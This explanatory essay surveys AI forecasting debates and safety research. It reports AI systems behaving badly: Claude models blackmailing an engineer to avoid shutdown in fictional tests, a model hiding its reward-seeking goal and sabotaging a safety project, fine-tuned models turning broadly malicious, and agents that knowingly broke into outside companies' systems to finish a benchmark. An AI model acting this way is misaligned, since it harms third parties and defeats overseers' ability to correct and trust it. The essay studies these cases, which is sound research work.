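A scientist who knew how developers had lengthened the horizon could have predicted some of this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. METR's update included a few such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard for designing evaluations and every model a year earlier was clearly below it. However, there are too few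 such tasks to measure a trend.

The same explanation gives a reason to expect the trend to slow. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 by moving compute out of pretraining. After that, it needs more chips. Kwa and colleagues also thought that limits on compute could slow the trend, and that training agents better and automating AI research could speed it up.

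Part of the recent acceleration might also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour. But the horizon has kept growing quickly since then, so this can't be the whole explanation.

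AI's contribution to research is the most disputed cause. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November, even in their most aggressive forecast. Several simple extrapolations now lead them to expect AI that can replace human researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they also modelled AI speeding up its own development, and kept only the simulated histories that match the new estimate, the median moved to February 2027. They could not work out why their earlier model had been wrong, so it is hard to know how much to trust the corrected one.

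### Cotra's estimate and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2020 Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with methods like those of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. Using the human brain as her main guide, she guessed how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain and how many training examples it would need, then multiplied the two to estimate the compute. Another of her estimates, or anchors, was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per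 cent by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, thought this approach could not work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, what builders know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Available compute rises fairly steadily, but knowledge is much harder to graph, and almost nobody has any idea how much compute each level of knowledge requires. The brain is evidence only of how much evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as computers had 20 watts of power. He argued that computers use computation differently from brains, just as they use energy differently.

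Yudkowsky had seen similar forecasts fail. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had counted the compute needed to run a mind but not to train one, because AI programs at the time needed little training. Cotra counted training, but Yudkowsky expected another change of method to make her estimate just as irrelevant. He also pointed out that her median was about 30 years away, as the writer Charles Platt had said AI forecasts always are.

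Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that builders would find different methods, not just faster versions of the same one, and tested her assumption on the past. Her assumption implied that a language model built without the transformer or any other technique invented after 2017 could match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Later evidence supports him. The scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs imply that doing without the transformer multiplies the compute required by about 130 at 10²¹ operations, roughly GPT-2's scale, although this extrapolates far beyond their small experiments.

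In the essay, an imaginary defender of the report replied that the estimate could at least be an upper limit. If brute force would succeed by 2050, better ideas could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew brute force would succeed. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. But he admitted that the defender had a point about the consistency of calling the estimate both uninformative and too late. He explained that the method gave very little information about the date, and that he separately believed AI would come sooner.

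Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks Cotra was right that more compute would keep producing better models, but that she erred mainly by underestimating the growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). She expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI's data put the factor at 10.7, largely because methods improved by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.3. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute required halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She had also said she had researched this part least. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

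A simplified calculation shows why this number mattered so much. Suppose the system needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3 had in 2020:

years needed = ln(10¹²) / ln(growth per year)

If growth is 3.6 times a year, reaching the requirement takes 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 12 years, until 2032. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only one or two years, so most of the argument about brains hardly affects the date. But the rate of progress in methods is uncertain. If methods improve 1.6 times a year, as the small controlled experiments suggest, the date is 2036.

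Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the weak part of Cotra's forecast. He also expected new methods to make her calculation useless, but so far her approach of treating better methods as a multiplier on compute has worked fairly well once the multiplier is corrected.

### Predictions that an idea is missing

Deutsch thought that AGI needed a new philosophical theory of how people create explanations. In 2025 three AI researchers also said that scaling up would not be enough, though they expected research, not philosophy, to supply what was missing. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research, and that models generalise far worse than people. LeCun said that bigger language models would not reach human level, and wanted systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Sutton wanted systems that learn continually from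 their own experience. If any of them is right, more compute will bring AGI sooner only by making the missing idea easier to find and test.

Some earlier predictions of this kind failed quickly. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

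In 2023 he made a more general argument. If each token has a probability e of making an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With one such error per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right. The formula is correct, but models can notice and repair many mistakes. In samples of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. A model that finishes a week's work half the time must be recovering from many errors.

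Yudkowsky's prediction about the GPT design is harder to score. The best models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4, and AI has proved open conjectures in mathematics. But besides enlarging the models, developers also added large-scale reinforcement learning and trained them to reason before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Someone who does count it could say that an idea was missing in 2021 and that researchers found it within about three years. A prediction that something is missing is hard to test unless the forecaster specifies in advance what would count as a new idea.

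It is too early to judge most of the 2025 claims. Sutskever's forecast ranges from about 2030 to 2045. In March 2025 LeCun said there was no way that scaling up language models would produce human-level AI within two years, a period that ends in March 2027. Models' poor results on judgement and real work give his view some support, as does Epoch AI's finding that models could not match a training method people had recently invented. His failed examples are a reason to distrust claims that language models can never do a particular task, but they don't show that these models have everything human-level AI requires.

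### A toy forecast

A toy forecast can show how much these disagreements matter. All the numbers are illustrative. The milestone is AI that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer. If scale is enough, it arrives in 2030. If an idea is missing, the wait for it starts in 2027, with the same chance of success every year and an average length of 15 years. Let q be the probability that an idea is missing and m the average wait in years. The probability of arrival by 2035 is then

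P = (1 − q) + q(1 − e^(−8/m))

If the average wait for a missing idea is 15 years, the chance of finding it by 2035 is 0.41. If AI triples the rate at which researchers find ideas, the average wait falls to 5 years and the chance rises to 0.80.

| Chance that an idea is missing | Arrival by 2035, ideas at the usual rate | Arrival by 2035, AI triples the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.77 | 0.92 |
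| 80 per cent | 0.53 | 0.84 |

At the usual rate, doubling the chance that an idea is missing lowers the probability of arrival by 2035 by 24 percentage points. If AI triples the rate, the same doubling lowers it by only 8 points. Someone who is certain that an idea is missing but expects AI to triple the rate should put the probability at 0.80, compared with 0.77 for someone who thinks an idea is probably not missing and expects no help from AI.

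The exact date at which scale would be enough matters much less, as long as it comes before 2035. Moving it from 2030 to 2033 changes nothing in the table, but moving it past 2035 reduces the 0.77 to 0.17. So whether METR's horizons are twice as long as they should be can matter a great deal to a forecast for 2027 and hardly at all to one for 2035. If progress on real work turned out to be much slower than progress on tests, that could affect both forecasts.

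For anyone who thinks an idea is probably missing, the forecast depends most on whether AI can speed up the search for it, and there is little direct evidence on that. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled covers all the work of improving models, much of which is engineering. If AI doubled the rate of new ideas instead of tripling it, the probabilities would be 0.86 and 0.72. The average wait of 15 years is just as uncertain, because deep learning has had only a handful of major breakthroughs to estimate it from.

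## How each view leads to an argument about safety

The three views also lead to different arguments about how to make AI safe. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can predict how training will change a model's behaviour in situations the training data don't cover. A 2025 experiment showed how badly researchers can predict this.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party, it sometimes listed leading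 Nazis and explained each choice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave bad answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48. The lower figure is the better guide, because the team chose the 48 questions in advance and picked the eight afterwards for their interesting answers. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that training on only 500 examples had little effect.

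Betley and colleagues also trained the model on similar code without the flaws, and the misbehaviour disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example to teach a computer security class. So the misbehaviour depended on the assistant doing something harmful to a user who didn't know, and not just on the code itself.

Evans knew of no theory that had predicted this result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he said that the team had described the experiment to people in "a little survey" without revealing the outcome, and that the respondents did not expect it. The survey was too small to show how many experts would have been wrong, but he thought most researchers were surprised.

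Other teams have since found the effect in many settings. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Evans described a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a setting close to the company's normal training. When researchers used this model on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

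However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also very sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

### Explanations found afterwards

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people, and post-training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. An assistant that secretly gives users flawed code is probably not helpful, so training on such code shifts the model towards a worse character. The model then plays that character when answering any question, including those unrelated to code.

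A toy calculation shows why the change might be broad. Suppose the model starts with a 99 per cent probability of playing a helpful assistant, 0.9 per cent of playing one that is malicious in general, and 0.1 per cent of playing one that is malicious only about code. Suppose each secretly flawed answer is 100 times as likely to come from either malicious assistant as from the helpful one. After two such answers, the generally malicious assistant has a probability of 89 per cent and the one malicious only about code has 10 per cent. Training on these answers can't change the ratio between the two, because both write the same code. If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the probabilities hardly change.

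Evans gives an informal version of this argument but says it isn't a full explanation, because neural networks can learn very specific behaviours. The calculation also predicts that the model will be malicious most of the time, but the real model gave bad answers to between 6 and 20 per cent of questions.

Wang and colleagues found evidence inside GPT-4o for the idea of a character. Of 2.1 million features, the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

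Nadaf tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned read the same answers twice, once with a note that the speaker was reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful, and recorded how its internal signals differed. He then removed these differences throughout fine-tuning. The rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions from the signals had no effect. But his intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show what makes that behaviour spread. And when he compared flawed code with the same code presented as teaching material, the teaching version led to at least as many bad answers, which the explanation does not predict.

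*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning removes the controls OpenAI had added, so the model reverts to something closer to a raw text predictor. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the reason for such broad generalisation contested.

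### Good behaviour that spreads, and good behaviour that does not

Developers want good behaviour to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the unethical option in three such tests.

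| Added training data | Tokens | Unethical choices, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Conversations advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The advice conversations used 28 times less data than the largest set of dilemmas and worked as well, even though the user faced the choice in them. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Normally Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents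 about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of the separate audits. A developer who does this has not fixed the problem and can no longer use those tests to detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

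Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely gave the model tools. They suggest that in situations the training had not covered, Claude fell back on what it had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name.

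Even these methods do not reliably succeed. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding that training models on a variety of beneficial values made them more sycophantic.

The idea of a character may explain why bad behaviour spreads from code to politics while good behaviour stays in one kind of story. Only an unpleasant assistant would secretly harm its users, but many kinds of assistant would refuse to blackmail someone, including one that has merely learned to recognise this sort of test. Fewer kinds of assistant fit the data when it also explains the refusal. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is consistent with the finding that data with explanations worked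 better.

### Test, release gradually and repair

On the engineering view, developers can make AI safe in roughly the way they made it capable. They test a model, release it first where mistakes do little harm, and fix the faults that appear. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable on less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

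Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment supports this approach. Researchers discovered the effect by testing a model, and they found ways to reduce it before they agreed on its cause. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that the models learned the task before they began misbehaving. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, when it still behaved normally. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues suppressed the effect in a model that already had it with only 200 harmless examples.

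Some fixes also work beyond the cases they were made for. The AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* tuned their methods on public safety tests. Their best methods reduced the failures on a test they had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Other repairs only appear to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour to correct it. The model did almost perfectly on the eight usual questions, but it still gave bad answers to two of them when the instructions before a question resembled those in the insecure-code data. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that a few good examples at first seemed to correct its models almost instantly. But the effect depended largely on the length of the answers, and once the researchers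 matched the lengths, they could make the models misbehave again.

Engineers can respond by testing more widely, as inspectors did with steam boilers, but a model, unlike a boiler, might behave differently when it is being watched. Evans describes a model in the Anthropic experiment that, when asked about its goals, reasoned that it really wanted as much reward as possible but that people wouldn't like this answer. It then replied that it wanted to be helpful. Researchers caught this because the model had written down its plan, and Evans is unsure how long such evidence will remain reliable.

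### Predicting what a dataset will do

People who hold the empirical-science view draw a different lesson from these repairs. Tests cover only the cases someone tries, so they want laws of generalisation that connect training data to behaviour in cases nobody has tried. Researchers could use such a law to predict whether a model will be aligned, as they now use scaling laws to predict its loss.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a start on predicting how training data changes a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy, became more common. This gave them more than 5,000 questions about a dataset's effect on a model, which a forecaster has to answer before the fine-tuning.

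Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case in which a failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts 1. The leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting how training would affect their own behaviour scored 0.45. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which an AI model reads the dataset and rates how coherently and how broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model to be trained already shows it. This forecaster scored 0.80, though they had fitted the formula only to weaker models and other datasets.

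That is good evidence that prediction is possible, but the predictions aren't accurate enough to rely on. The forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, but only about 22 per cent of the real cases were failures. If it is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, then out of 1,000 real cases it would catch about 153 of the 220 failures and raise 236 false alarms. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and Chen and colleagues mostly measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

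A law of generalisation would also have to account for what a model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values, which a forecaster who looked only at the examples could not have predicted.

### Failures that no present system shows

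On the philosophical view, the decisive failures will appear only in more capable systems. Even a law that fits every existing model might therefore fail when it matters most, so researchers have to reason about more capable systems in advance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones.

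Steinhardt supports part of this view. He expects larger systems to fail in ways that no present system does, and thinks these failures may appear too quickly for developers to wait for them before acting. He also finds thought experiments useful, because people otherwise compare future systems only with current ones or with humans. But he believes that findings about current systems carry over surprisingly well to future ones, which counts against relying on reasoning alone.

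Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides of Steinhardt's position. A researcher who had tried insecure code only on small open models would probably have found nothing. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is wrong to give someone flawed code without telling them, which would explain why this failure appears in more capable models. But once researchers knew what to look for, they produced the effect in small models with other data, such as bad medical advice. Chen and colleagues also had some success predicting the failures of stronger models from those of weaker ones. So researchers may still be able to study an effect in small models when it first appears in a large one.

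David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by thought alone. This is an objection to long arguments about a superintelligent machine, which have many steps that nobody can check. An error in any step may invalidate the conclusion, which is a reason to hold it tentatively. The objection doesn't favour optimism, because experience with present models is no evidence about machines unlike them either.

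### Soares's three obstacles

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, agrees that safety requires a science of AI, but doubts that it would be enough. In his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he wrote that AI used to be a science because its researchers were trying to understand minds, even though they failed. He thought most researchers had since given up that aim and instead trained enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He considered the prospects of aligning AI smarter than people to be quite dim without a science of artificial minds.

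His first obstacle is that researchers who came to understand an AI could make it more capable before they could make it safe. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Researchers have to untangle the mess to aim the system at a chosen goal, but untangling it will also make the system think faster and make fewer mistakes. He guesses that the flaws that hinder an architecture's performance are easier to see than the flaws in its goals. Somebody would then use the early insights to build more powerful systems before the work on goals was finished.

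The second obstacle is telling real solutions from false ones. Soares imagines regulators who have to decide which company may proceed. One company points out that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI showed no ability to deceive in tests, and a third that its AI acts submissively. Without an accepted theory, the regulators can't tell which of these matters, and the companies that want to move fastest have money and influence.

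The last obstacle is that a theory has to work the first time it counts. Soares compares this to testing a future dictator called Bob by temporarily putting him in charge of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still throw him out, but this is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that could really take power would be in a situation that no test had reproduced. Newton's mechanics passed countless tests, but it would still give wrong answers to an engineer sending a craft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

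Some of the history of deep learning is evidence for the first obstacle Soares describes. Induction heads and attention sinks helped designers build better models, and µP made training cheaper without making it safer. But the size of the gain matters. If effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, a discovery that doubles efficiency brings every later model forward by three and a half months. If the discovery also helps alignment, it may well be worth that acceleration. A discovery that multiplies efficiency by 1,000 would bring later models forward by almost three years, which seems closer to what Soares fears from a full understanding.

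Some discoveries about how models work help with safety but have no obvious use for making models more capable. For example, developers can use the toxic persona feature to detect a misaligned model. Developers also keep finding more efficient methods by trial and error, so if researchers avoided studying how models work, they would not slow capability progress much. They would mainly lose the chance to get the safety benefits in time.

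A commenter disputed the essay's picture of science, arguing that AI became more scientific once researchers had working systems to study, because earlier theories had been judged mostly by the status of the people who proposed them. The commenter added that the Wright brothers solved steering only after long work on a glider that flew well. The history only partly supports this. The Wrights tested wing twisting on a kite in 1899, before their first glider, but they added a movable rudder only after flying their better glider of 1902 and learning why it sometimes spun out of a turn. They worked on steering and lift together, and progress on each helped with the other.

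Soares says that a team's ability to identify strange failures in advance, instead of by trial and error, is evidence that could help regulators with the second obstacle. Chen and colleagues' forecasts are a modest test of that ability, and a regulator could score them without understanding the theory behind them.

Steinhardt's claim that findings carry over only partly answers the third obstacle. It gives a reason to expect much of what researchers learn in the laboratory to hold later, but one important exception would be enough for Soares's argument. People who favour gradual release can add that if each system is only a little more powerful than the last, there need not be a single moment that counts as the first critical try. That reply depends on power increasing in small steps and on developers stopping when a step goes badly.

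Soares concluded that humanity should stop building more powerful AI and look for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. His second choice was to make AI a science again, but only if someone could first prevent others from misusing the results.

### Whether alignment needs understanding first

Nguyen takes a less drastic view in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that understanding has to come before performance in alignment. Kutasov and colleagues' work supports this view in one respect. When they trained a model on situations like those in the tests, it got the score they wanted but still misbehaved elsewhere. A capability score raised this way would also mislead a developer, but users would soon notice that the product was no better. Misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations could go unnoticed for much longer.

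But the same work also shows trial and error succeeding. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data, and some of what helped surprised them. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations reduced misbehaviour even though the tools were no use for the task. They had ideas about why their methods worked, but nothing like a theory they could have used to choose between them. A separate audit that they had not trained on saved them from a false success. At least for present models, then, developers can improve alignment without much theory if they keep some good tests in reserve. But the more methods developers select using the reserved tests, the less trustworthy those tests will also become.

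### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned to solve a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote one agent's written reasoning in *Behind the Curtain*. The agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it improved security.

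Anthropic disclosed four cases between late July and early September in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found that they had not tried to conceal their actions, though Lindsey mentions other cases in which AI systems did.

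An engineer can point out that people found these faults, investigated them and changed their procedures, and that better isolation would have prevented the Claude break-ins whatever the models were inclined to do. But the incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expect a system to prove reliable on minor tasks before it gets near anything important, and these systems reached other companies' computers during testing.

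For the empirical scientist, the main problem is that it was hard to establish what had happened. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they said the agents were often unreliable. VandeHei and Allen quote Hubinger, who wrote in September that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. A law that predicted how far an agent will go to finish an impossible task would have been more useful here than another benchmark score.

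The evidence for the philosophical view is mixed. Its supporters have long argued that a system pursuing almost any goal may break rules that stand in its way, and the OpenAI agents did this knowingly. But they were trying to finish a benchmark, not to take power, and they left a written record. The Claude cases are even weaker evidence about Soares's Bob. Those models had been told that nothing was real, so their behavior is evidence of carelessness but doesn't show what they would do with an opportunity they believed was real.

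In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. Their opinions are weaker evidence than the test results would be, but the companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge the results.

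Someone who trusts testing can argue that the tests worked because they revealed the danger before release. This holds only if a model is harmless until a company releases it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own models' break-ins during tests are a good reason to believe that claim.
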